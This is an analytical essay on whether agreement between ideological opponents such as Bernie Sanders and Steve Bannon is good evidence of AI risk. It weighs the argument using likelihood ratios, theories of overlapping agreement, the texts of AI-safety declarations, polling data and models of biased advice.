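# When agreement between ideological opponents is strong evidence of AI risk

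## The argument from agreement, and how to weigh it

In an argument from agreement, someone infers that a claim is probably true because opponents both accept it. If two neighbours who quarrel about everything both report a smell of gas, a third has more reason to check the pipes than if only one had complained. Commentators in the United States now reason this way about artificial intelligence. Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser in Donald Trump's White House, agree on little else, yet both warn that advanced AI is dangerous, and many people take this as a sign that the danger is real. A person can assess how much evidence their agreement provides without first deciding whether AI is dangerous.

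Donald Kendal, who directs the Emerging Issues Center at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the plainest version of the inference in December 2025. He was responding to Bernie Sanders's Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. The two men had been on opposite sides of the fights over single-payer health care and the Green New Deal, and Kendal was startled that the op-ed read like something he could have written. In *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, published in The Blaze, he concluded that when a socialist and a free-market conservative "diagnose the same disease", the symptoms are usually too obvious to ignore.

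Jon Stokes, a co-founder of the technology site Ars Technica who now builds AI writing tools, made a similar argument after interviewing Bannon for The Blaze's *Silicon Rebellion*. His example was the Vatican and the "rationalists" of Silicon Valley, a mostly atheist community in which fear of a machine takeover is common. If both are publicly worried about the same thing, Stokes wrote, "you know it's a big deal". In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, said that no other issue has Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

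Cumming's remark is about a shared fight, which helps to pass laws whether or not it is evidence of anything, because a senator's vote counts in full even if the senator copied the opinion from a colleague. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported on an event that the Future of Life Institute organised in September 2026, at which Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology altogether. That disagreement is a serious problem for anyone counting votes, but it matters much less for the argument from agreement, because people can agree about a danger and disagree about how to address it. Kendal also expected to disagree with Sanders over remedies.

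Some concessions across party lines rest on insiders' testimony rather than on agreement between opponents. A writer at Hot Air (2025), a conservative site, professed to detest socialism but conceded that Sanders had a legitimate point about AI, because Sanders had quoted Elon Musk and Bill Gates, who know the industry from the inside. Their testimony would have persuaded the writer no matter who quoted it.

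### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument from agreement has four premises:

1. The camps accept the same claim. (A camp is a group whose members share commitments that shape their opinions on many questions.)
2. Their biases are opposed: influences unrelated to the truth push them towards different answers.
3. They reached the claim from separate sources.
4. Each camp can tell, better than chance, whether the claim is true.

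The argument is strong only if all four conditions hold, and Kendal's column shows how hard that is to establish even in a favorable case. Kendal and Sanders lean in different directions on markets and regulation, but not on large technology companies. Kendal had spent years fighting what he regards as censorship by those companies, and he shares Sanders's alarm about "tech oligarchs". The case is stronger on sources, because Kendal helped Beck write a book in 2023 that warned of rapid automation, two years before Sanders's op-ed. He is therefore very unlikely to have taken that worry from Sanders, though both could have taken it from the same forecasts.

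Stokes's feature contains a counterexample to his own inference. By his account, the left-wing journalist Karen Hao and the right-wing Bannon have both warned that data centres drain scarce water. Stokes calls that issue "essentially fake" and says the centres account for about 0.2% of American freshwater consumption. He argues that the populist right and the left see the same handful of technology billionaires as enemies, and that each side will use whatever weakens them. If Stokes is right about water, a shared enemy can lead opponents to agree on a mistake, and that motive would apply just as well to claims about AI's larger dangers.

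Philosophers have written a great deal about how to respond when others disagree with you, but rather little about how to respond when they agree. Uppsala University's *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, a project funded by the Swedish Research Council from 2021 to 2024, set out to determine when, if ever, agreement is a reason to accept a claim. Philosophers may have expected a theory of disagreement to cover agreement as well, but the project description gives grounds for doubting that it would. Suppose you study some weather data and become 70% confident that next year will be wet. An expert then tells you that 70% is exactly the confidence the data support. You have learned that you read the data correctly, but you have no reason to move to 80%. Similarly, if Kendal and Sanders read the same reports on automation and both read them well, their agreement is evidence that they read the reports correctly,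 but it adds nothing to the evidence in the reports.

Another difference favours the argument. Many philosophers hold that you may ignore disagreement from people who are worse placed than you to judge a question, but agreement from such people can still count. The classic support for this is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. According to the theorem, if each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With members who are right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. So the fact that Sanders and Bannon are not computer scientists is not a decisive objection. But the majority becomes much more reliable than its members only when there are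 many independent judgements, and two camps add few, however many people they contain, if those people take their opinions from their camp.

Researchers at Uppsala University use robustness to explain why agreement between opponents should be stronger evidence than agreement between friends. They propose that people are independent to the extent that the same doubts about reliability do not apply to all of them. If people with different background assumptions reach the same conclusion, it still has support when one set of assumptions turns out to be flawed. Earlier disagreement is useful because it is a sign that their assumptions really did differ. In the case of AI, however, the camps must differ on assumptions that bear on AI. A disagreement over health insurance, for example, is weak evidence that two people would make different mistakes about machine intelligence.

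### Three things "AI risk" can mean

We have to specify a claim before we can ask whether both camps accept it. "AI risk" can refer to harms AI already causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped produce, lists scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. Sanders would add the emotional pull of chatbots on teenagers. He cites a poll that found 72% of teenagers have used AI for companionship.

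The phrase can also refer to large social disruption, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of power that ends democracy. In his op-ed, Sanders cites his own report's estimate that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade.

AI risk can also mean that humans lose control of AI systems more capable than they are, and perhaps die out as a result. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which AI experts and public figures signed in 2023, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

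For weighing agreement, it is more useful to sort AI risks by what would have to be true for each warning to be right than by cause. A person can be sure that AI-assisted fraud is common and still think human extinction is a fantasy. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which puts loss of control in the same category as ordinary unreliability.

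Public warnings often run the three together. The subheading of Sanders's Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, says that AI "kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race". A conservative could accept everything before the "maybe", reject the rest, and still report agreeing with Sanders about AI. Kendal's column on the op-ed comes close to this. It endorses Sanders on corporate power, jobs, privacy and democracy, but does not take up his question of whether humans could lose control of the planet, though it closes with a warning that people may one day no longer make the most important choices. Stokes says more explicitly that he does not believe in superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. His "big deal" is a judgement about importance. The Philadelphia Inquirer also notes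 that the new allies of the AI safety movement do not necessarily share its most extreme fears.

The left is also divided on extinction risk. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) places Sanders among those who fear a literal apocalypse, while others regard such talk as more hype for the industry. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) takes Sanders's side but reports that many on the left dismiss the alarm as "criti-hype", criticism that flatters AI companies by exaggerating the power of their products.

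Agreement between ideological opponents adds little where harms are already on record, because anyone can examine the record. It would be most useful for judging loss of control, where direct evidence is hardest to interpret, but the published examples show the least agreement about that risk.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The probability that someone gives a claim before hearing new evidence is the prior. To update it, turn it into odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Then multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false:

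*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

A reader can weigh agreement between opponents using the odds form of Bayes' rule. Say the reader gives a particular AI catastrophe a 10% probability, or odds of 1:9, and then learns that two opposed camps are both warning of it. If their joint warning is three times as probable when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds rise to 3:9, or 25%. If it is ten times as probable, they rise to 10:9, or about 53%. If it is equally probable either way, the reader's estimate stays at 10%.

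By this rule, a surprising agreement can still be weak evidence. Kendal was surprised to agree with Sanders, and Stokes's pairing of the Vatican with the rationalists is striking because it is unexpected. But if an alliance had a 2% chance of forming when the danger was real and a 1% chance when it was not, it would be surprising in both cases, and the ratio would be only 2.

An invented example shows what each premise contributes. Suppose a camp sounds the alarm 60% of the time when a danger is real and 20% of the time when there is none. The 20% is its false-alarm rate, and its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a second camp with the same record also sounds the alarm, the two ratios multiply to 9, provided that all four premises hold and the camps' opinions are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that once you know whether the danger is real, one camp's opinion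 tells you nothing more about the other's. Each other row of the table breaks one premise.

| Situation | Chance of the observation if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps warn, and all four premises hold | 36% | 4% | 9 | 50% |
| Both warn, but the second copies the first | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Both warn, but a shared distrust makes their false alarms coincide more often | 36% | 12% | 3 | 25% |
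| Both warn, but the second warns half the time whatever the facts | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| The first warns of this danger; the second warns only of a different one | 24% | 16% | 1.5 | 14% |

In the three middle cases, the second camp adds no evidence. In the last case, its failure to warn is evidence against the danger, because it had a fair chance of noticing it. This assumes that the second camp considered the danger. A columnist who leaves extinction out of a short article provides much weaker evidence than one who, like Stokes, considers superintelligence and rejects it.

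We count an observation as strong evidence if its likelihood ratio is at least 10. This threshold is a convention, and the difference between 9 and 10 is unimportant, but a ratio that high is hard to reach. The two camps in the example are fairly reliable and satisfy every premise, yet their agreement falls just short. Two equally good and independent camps would each need a ratio of about 3.2 to reach 10 together. Even then, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. A ratio of 10 raises a prior of 30% to 81%, but a prior of 1% to only about 9%.

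## What the opponents agree on

The argument from agreement requires two camps to hold the same belief about a danger. But people also call it agreement when opponents back the same policy, sign the same text or attack the same enemy, all of which they can do without sharing that belief.

Sanders and Kendal both expect automation to put many people out of work, a prediction that can be checked against what happens.

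On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, wanted states to stay free to protect children and musicians. Other opponents of the measure disliked the federal government overriding state legislatures. Even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost. Senators therefore had several reasons to vote for removal even if they thought advanced AI was perfectly safe.

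Sanders and Bannon both oppose the industry's power. Curi reported that at the September 2026 assembly, Bannon echoed Sanders's attack on that power and declared that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". A person can hold that view of technology billionaires and still think their products are weak.

The coalition's published texts are the best evidence of what its members jointly accept, and they are short enough to check line by line.

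### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Bannon, Beck, Nader and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with about 900 other people and 313 organisations. It contains 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, "the human experience", liberty, and the accountability of companies.

Signatories do not have to accept every principle. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute distributes, a line above the list states that they "agree with the spirit" of the principles. Some qualified their support. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, attached a statement that supports the spirit of the principles but asks readers to recognise AI's limitations, on the grounds that it cannot replace the knowledge and hands-on work that many jobs require. That view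 is hard to reconcile with expecting superintelligence soon. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the "animating vision" but thought that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

No principle contains a probability, and the word "extinction" does not appear. By a generous count, six of the 33 make most sense to someone who thinks that a catastrophe or an irreversible loss of control is at least possible:

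- a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and the public strongly supports it
- an off-switch for powerful systems
- a ban on systems designed to replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction
- outside review, before development, of highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control
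- criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm
- a rule against developments that would irreversibly limit humanity's future options

Even these principles commit a signatory to very little. Someone can want an off-switch on AI without expecting a catastrophe, just as factory owners fit off-switches to lathes. The other 27 principles are compatible with a belief that AI will never threaten humanity's survival. They include shared prosperity, no bailouts for AI companies, labels on AI-generated content, privacy rights, and a ban on products that exploit children's emotional attachment. A parent who worries about chatbots and an economist who worries about monopolies could both sincerely sign without saying anything about loss of control.

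### What a signature on a ban reveals

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) is much narrower. It calls only for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". Bannon, Beck and Rice signed this one too. A preface lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction, but signatories did not have to say which they shared.

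*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects the reasons some signatories gave. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "turn us all into slop junkies" and earn fortunes from advertising, which he said is what the big companies mean by superintelligence. Russell and Gordon-Levitt signed the same one-sentence statement, but they seem to have been thinking of different technologies.

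The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* was more informative in this respect because it named extinction. Its signatories accepted at least that AI could cause extinction and that this is worth working to prevent. A wider range of people signed the later texts, which committed them to less about the danger.

Even a signatory who has exactly the right technology in mind may think a catastrophe very unlikely. Suppose that superintelligence would end in catastrophe with probability *p* and would otherwise bring a large benefit. A ban that works avoids the loss and gives up the benefit. Someone who compares the two should back the ban whenever

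*p × loss > (1 − p) × benefit*

If the loss is 100 times as large as the benefit, this holds whenever *p* is greater than 1/101, or about 1%. The threshold is about 9% if the loss is 10 times the benefit, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. Doubts about whether a ban would work raise the threshold, but not by much. If a ban would prevent only half of the catastrophes and still forfeit the whole benefit, a person who counts the loss as 100 times the benefit should back it at any probability above about 2%. A person who sees no benefit in superintelligence, which is apparently Moore's view, should back a ban at any probability above zero, and a person who thinks it immoral to build such a machine should back one whatever the probability.

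Support for a ban is therefore a poor guide to how likely someone thinks the danger is, even when that support is reasonable. If a signatory thinks the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the ban, their signature shows that they put the risk above 1%. But they would have signed at either 2% or 60%, so the signature doesn't show whether they consider the danger remote or likely. A refusal to sign could be more informative, at least from someone who also thinks the loss would be enormous and the ban would work.

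### Agreement without shared reasons

Legal and political theorists have long studied people who agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called this an "incompletely theorized agreement" and distinguished three kinds. People may accept a general principle but disagree about what it implies, as when people who all condemn murder disagree about abortion. They may accept a mid-level principle, such as a rule against racial discrimination, but disagree about both the theory behind it and particular cases. Or they may agree on a particular outcome, and on a modest rule that explains it, without any shared theory. The last kind interested Sunstein most, because judges who disagree about the nature of justice still have to decide cases.

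John Rawls had described something similar in *Political Liberalism* (1993) as an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice for their own reasons. A devout person might defend religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because no church should have power over unbelievers. Sunstein thought Rawls was mainly interested in people who can agree on abstractions despite disagreeing about particulars, whereas he was interested in the reverse. Most of the Declaration consists of abstractions, such as the principle that AI's benefits should be widely shared, while the Senate vote was an agreement on a particular.

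In one of Sunstein's examples, people agree on protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some believe in duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine. Their agreement strengthens the case for protection, because if any one argument is flawed, the others still support the policy. But it is not evidence that a particular beetle contains a medicine, since only one group believes that. Similarly, if a trade unionist fears for jobs, a pastor fears for human dignity and a computer scientist fears extinction, their joint support for a ban may be a good argument for the ban, but it gives a reader only the computer scientist's opinion that extinction is a risk.

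Sunstein also points out that people can know something without being able to explain it. Most of us know that hot air rises but could not say why. So two camps could both be right that advanced AI is dangerous even if their reasons are different or muddled. But both would have to believe that it is dangerous, and the texts do not establish that they do.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed applying Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They were concerned about a split between researchers who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and researchers who work on the long-term risks of far more capable systems. They argued that when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent, the two groups should set the disagreement aside and push for policies both want. Their candidates included norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military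 AI, and measures against disinformation. They hoped policymakers would then see a community of experts with a coherent agenda instead of a collection of interest groups.

This is sensible advice for people who want to change the law, but it makes the united front harder to use as evidence. The participants have deliberately left out their disagreement about the risks, which an outsider would need to know about. Stix and Maas acknowledge other drawbacks. An incompletely theorized agreement is a stopgap that may cut short a useful debate. It can also settle on principles too vague to guide action, which they describe as the worst of both worlds. And it can be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits, so a new question may suddenly break it.

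At the September assembly, Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted a joint pause and Bannon wanted an embargo. This dispute matters for the argument from agreement only if it comes from different views of the danger, which it might. A joint pause makes most sense if advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it, while an embargo makes most sense if the danger is that a rival will have it. But Bannon also demanded tougher restrictions at home and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence everywhere, so he does not seem to think an American version would be safe. He may share Sanders's fear of AI itself and only doubt that China would keep a treaty, but the two proposals alone do not settle whether he does.

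### What the polls ask

Pollsters can ask everyone the same question, whereas people may sign an open letter for different reasons. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63%, for February. Majorities in both parties say AI is developing too fast, according to AP-NORC and to YouGov (2026), which asked a similar question for The Economist.

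The size of the majority depends heavily on the trade-offs a poll presents. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), respondents chose between two visions. In the first, AI serves people, humans stay in charge, children and privacy are safe, and companies answer for harms. In the second, AI moves fast, companies avoid heavy rules and markets decide what works. The first won by 80% to 10%. The institute had an interest in the result, since the poll tested principles from its own Declaration, and the first vision included no drawbacks. Less than three weeks later, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might allow a country like China to take the lead. Only 43% thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, while 33% chose strict rules and 23% were unsure. The two questions are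 not equivalent, but most of the majority's lead disappeared when the question mentioned a possible drawback of regulation.

| Source | Dates and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| YouGov, for The Economist | 29 May–1 June 2026, adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
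| Napolitan News Service | 9–10 March 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Limited regulation is a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China lead | 42% | 48% |
| Future of Life Institute | 19–20 February 2026, 1,004 likely voters | Prefer the vision with humans in charge and strong oversight | 89% (Harris voters) | 73% (Trump voters) |

The parties differed by 5 points on the pace of AI in YouGov's poll and by 22 points in AP-NORC's. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain. Republicans may have moved towards his position over the summer, but differences between the pollsters' methods could also explain the wider gap.

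None of the questions in the table is about the probability of a catastrophe. A person who says AI is developing too fast may be thinking of the job market, schools or the courts. AP-NORC came somewhat closer to loss of control when it asked about priorities for government. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, with similar shares in both parties. The parties differed on other goals, with Republicans putting more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. Respondents could have taken "human control" to mean preventing a machine takeover or making sure that a person reviews a loan application. Fortune quoted Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* but whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

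The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. The finding is more believable because it is awkward for a group that wants people to worry about catastrophe, but it also helps the group justify spending money on persuasion.

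The strongest polling evidence of a shared worry about superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute. In its February poll, 69% agreed that development should be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, and 9% disagreed. The figure for a similar question was 64% in the release that accompanied the earlier Statement. In that release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, so his figure would include people who wanted only some regulation or had no opinion. The 69% figure is more careful, but it measures support for a ban, which people can favor while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely.

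### Does vagueness buy agreement?

A recent study casts doubt on the general idea that vague proposals win support from both sides. A sceptic could use that idea to argue that the coalition exists only because its texts are vague enough for left and right to read their own meanings into them, and that the agreement would vanish if someone spelled the principles out.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a proposal's ambiguity by how much people disagree about what it permits. A varied group of raters judges whether the proposal allows each of a set of concrete cases. If their average judgement of a case is *x*, from 0 (not allowed) to 1 (allowed), the case scores 4*x*(1 − *x*). A case scores 0 if everyone gives the same clear answer, 0.36 if opinion splits 90 to 10, and 1 if it splits evenly. The proposal's ambiguity is its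 average score across the cases.

They then applied the measure to four public consultations on Pol.is, a website where participants vote on one another's short statements and software groups them by how they vote. One was about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three were about climate policy in Austria. The researchers measured a statement's support across the divide by the lower of the two groups' rates of agreement, so a statement accepted by 80% of one group and 30% of the other would score 30%. If vagueness increased agreement, more ambiguous statements should have scored higher. The researchers found no stable link of that kind in any of the four consultations. In the one about energy, more ambiguous statements tended to rank slightly lower.

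An analysis of a British experiment supports the same conclusion. Small groups rated statements that an AI system had written to capture their common ground. When the statements were more ambiguous, fewer participants strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed little, so vagueness seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without winning over opponents.

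This is only modest evidence about the Declaration. Language models simulated the human raters in these analyses, and Dong and colleagues had checked the simulated ratings against human ones only for 20 university speech policies, where the correlation was a moderate 0.48. The data are also correlational, so clearer statements might have done better because they were more sensible or better written. The participants were ordinary people who voted on statements for a public consultation. The heads of unions, churches and campaign groups have reputations to protect and members to answer to, so they may value room for interpretation much more. Dong and colleagues allow that ambiguity may sometimes help elites strike bargains.

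## Biases that pull in opposite directions

Even if Sanders and Bannon hold the same belief about advanced AI, each may hold it for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Upbringing, income and political loyalty shape what people believe, and philosophers call them irrelevant factors when they have no bearing on whether the belief is true. Their influence is usually a reason to doubt a belief, but Lossau (2021) argued in *The Significance of Agreement Despite Irrelevant Factors* that it can also make an agreement more convincing.

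Suppose political loyalty pulls liberals towards one answer and conservatives towards the opposite one. If they give the same answer anyway, loyalty cannot be the whole explanation. Something else must have outweighed it on at least one side, and Lossau takes this as a sign that it was evidence. That would explain why agreement between liberals and conservatives about infrastructure spending or free speech makes headlines.

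The argument shows only that evidence moved at least one side. A side already inclined to accept the conclusion had no bias against it to overcome. If socialists tend to believe the worst of large corporations, a socialist who warns about AI companies may be following that tendency. In that case, any evidence the agreement adds must come from the other side.

### An eager camp and a reluctant camp

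The camps' contributions to the evidence can be lopsided, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose an eager camp, which already dislikes the industry, sounds the alarm 90% of the time when a danger is real and 80% when it is not. A reluctant camp, whose ideology inclines it to deny the danger, does so 40% of the time when the danger is real and 5% when it is not. The table assumes that all the camps are conditionally independent.

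| Who warns | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eager camp (no other camp consulted) | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11% |
| A reluctant camp (no other camp consulted) | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |
| One eager and one reluctant camp | 36% | 4% | 9 | 50% |
| Two eager camps | 81% | 64% | 1.27 | 12% |
| Two reluctant camps | 16% | 0.25% | 64 | 88% |

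The eager camp's warning is very weak evidence, since it would probably have come anyway. The reluctant camp misses more than half of all real dangers, but it raises so few false alarms that its warning alone lifts a 10% estimate to 47%. Adding the eager camp's warning lifts the estimate by another three percentage points.

The bottom row shows that agreement between two reluctant camps on the same side of politics would be far better evidence than agreement between opponents, if the two camps judged separately. Opposed biases are still useful, because when two camps lean in opposite directions on a question, one of them must be reluctant to give whatever answer they agree on.

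The eager camp's silence is more informative than its warnings. Silence is twice as likely when there is no danger (20%) as when there is one (10%), so it halves the odds of danger. If people who distrust technology companies examined a new product closely and raised no concerns, that would be reassuring.

A camp can be reluctant to sound the alarm without being any worse at reading evidence. In a simple example, two camps receive equally good but noisy evidence, in the form of a score that averages 0 when there is no danger and 1 when there is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The camps differ only in how high a score they require before sounding the alarm. The eager camp requires a score above −0.84. It raises a false alarm 80% of the time and catches 97% of real dangers, so its alarm is 1.2 times as likely when there is danger as when there is none. The reluctant camp requires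 a score above 1.64. It raises a false alarm only 5% of the time and catches 26% of real dangers, so its alarm is 5.2 times as likely when there is danger.

However, a reluctant camp's warning is evidence of risk only if the camp is more likely to warn when the risk is real. The result also depends heavily on the camp's false-alarm rate. If that rate is 20% rather than 5%, the camp's ratio falls from 8 to 2, and the joint ratio from 9 to 2.25. Telling 5% from 20% would take a long record of the camp's past alarms about similar technologies, and few technologies are much like advanced AI.

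### Advisers with known leanings

Political scientists and economists have studied the same problem as one of taking advice. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modelled a rational decision maker whose advisers are sometimes wrong. He showed that under some reasonable conditions it is rational to choose sources that favour what one already believes over neutral ones, even if they are no easier to consult. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the model to foreign policy. A president who is considering a war learns little when a hawk recommends it, but learns more from a hawk who advises against it than from a neutral adviser who does the same.

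*Audi Alteram Partem* (Nunnari and Montanari, 2025) found that participants generally gave too much weight to advice that matched an expert's bias and too little to advice that went against it. In the experiment, 201 American participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn after consulting one of two kinds of expert. A "blue" expert who knew the colour reported it truthfully, while one who did not know always said blue. So if a blue expert said red, the ball was certainly red. Yet in every version of the game, at least 14% of the guesses that followed such a report were still blue. If people treat political warnings the same way, they give too little weight to warnings from a camp that is reluctant to make them. But the participants knew exactly how each expert was biased, and nobody knows exactly how Bannon is biased.

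Advisers may also choose their words to influence the decision. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyses a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. The decision maker never gains by consulting the second expert if both are biased in the same direction, but always gains by consulting both if they are biased in opposite directions, in which case a longer debate with rebuttals may bring out the whole truth. This is a good argument for hearing both sides, but it depends on each expert having a reason to expose the other, which speakers who take turns at a rally for a shared cause do not have.

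Opposed advisers are not always better, either. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, which models a principal who delegates to experts instead of only listening to them, the principal prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. The independence of an adviser's information also matters. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, considered a leader who can consult a like-minded adviser, whose information may overlap with the leader's own, or a more biased one with independent information. The leader faces a trade-off between less bias and more new information.

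Voters have a similar problem when a government proposes a drastic change. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models a government that knows more than the public about current circumstances. When a right-wing government proposes a right-wing policy, voters cannot easily tell whether circumstances require it or the party always wants it. They have less reason for suspicion when a left-wing government proposes the same policy. Cukierman and Tommasi conclude that popular support depends on which politician proposes which policy.

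The title refers to Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist who opened relations with communist China. In a 1995 draft, Cukierman and Tommasi also cited Menachem Begin, the hawkish Israeli prime minister who gave up the Sinai peninsula for peace with Egypt, and Carlos Menem, the Peronist president who brought market reforms to Argentina. In their model, moderate right-wing policies are more likely to come from the right, but extreme right-wing policies are more likely to come from the left. The model applies best to large, rare changes whose results voters will see only after voting. Warnings about superintelligence fit that description fairly well. The draft also offers a counterexample in Margaret Thatcher, who privatised British industries as her ideology would have predicted.

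Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, added a distinction between issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle agree, and issues that depend on values, where they could not. In their model, politicians know which kind of issue they face but voters do not, so when a right-wing president backs a left-wing policy, voters can infer that the facts favour it.

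In Cukierman and Tommasi's model, voters are unsure about the government's ideology, because parties change through internal struggles that outsiders can't follow closely. A surprising proposal may therefore mean that circumstances have changed, or only that the party has. When an American conservative calls for strict controls on AI companies, the call is stronger evidence of AI risk if conservatives still dislike regulating business as much as they once did. If populists have since made hostility to technology companies part of being a conservative, the call is weaker evidence because it fits conservative ideology.

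### Surprising endorsements

Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, tested whether American voters make allowances for bias. They combined daily surveys from the months before the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections with the dates on which newspapers endorsed a candidate. Of the 32,014 people in the sample, about 12% took the survey after their newspaper had published its endorsement. Knight and Chiang used each paper's ownership and its readers' earlier preferences to estimate how likely it was to endorse the Democrat. For 2000, they estimated 90% for The New York Times and 17% for The Dallas Morning News. They then compared readers' voting intentions before and after the endorsement.

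Readers moved towards the endorsed candidate, and they moved further when the endorsement was out of character. By Knight and Chiang's estimates, fewer than 1% of readers switched when The New York Times endorsed Al Gore or The Dallas Morning News endorsed George W. Bush. About 3% switched when the Denver Post endorsed Gore and the Chicago Sun-Times endorsed Bush. Those two endorsements were only mildly surprising. According to Brown University, where Knight works, the estimates had given the Denver Post a 35% chance of choosing Gore and the Chicago paper a 58% chance. If mild surprise can triple an endorsement's influence, a real reversal might increase it much more, though the data contain few reversals.

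These figures are estimates from a model fitted to all the newspapers together, not separate before-and-after counts at each one. When Knight and Chiang treated every endorsement as equally credible, they found only a small effect that could have been due to chance. The main result also weakened in some of their checks. It became only marginally significant when they allowed each paper's readers to follow their own trend, and it lost significance when they estimated a paper's leaning from the views of local residents instead of those of its readers. The main effect was strongest among moderates.

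The study also measures persuasion rather than truth. Readers gave more weight to surprising endorsements, as they should according to the theory, but the data don't show whether those who switched chose the better candidate. Similarly, if voters take Bannon's warnings about AI more seriously than Sanders's, that shows how they view Bannon but not whether the warnings are correct.

### Opinions that come in bundles

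Real political camps hold opinions on dozens of questions, and those opinions cluster in ways that are hard to justify. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* cites a survey of 406 Americans about nine political claims. People who considered illegal immigration a serious problem tended to oppose gun control, and people who wanted a higher minimum wage tended to think that the police unfairly target African Americans. These correlations were around 0.4, roughly the correlation between height and weight among male college students. A single left-right dimension accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers.

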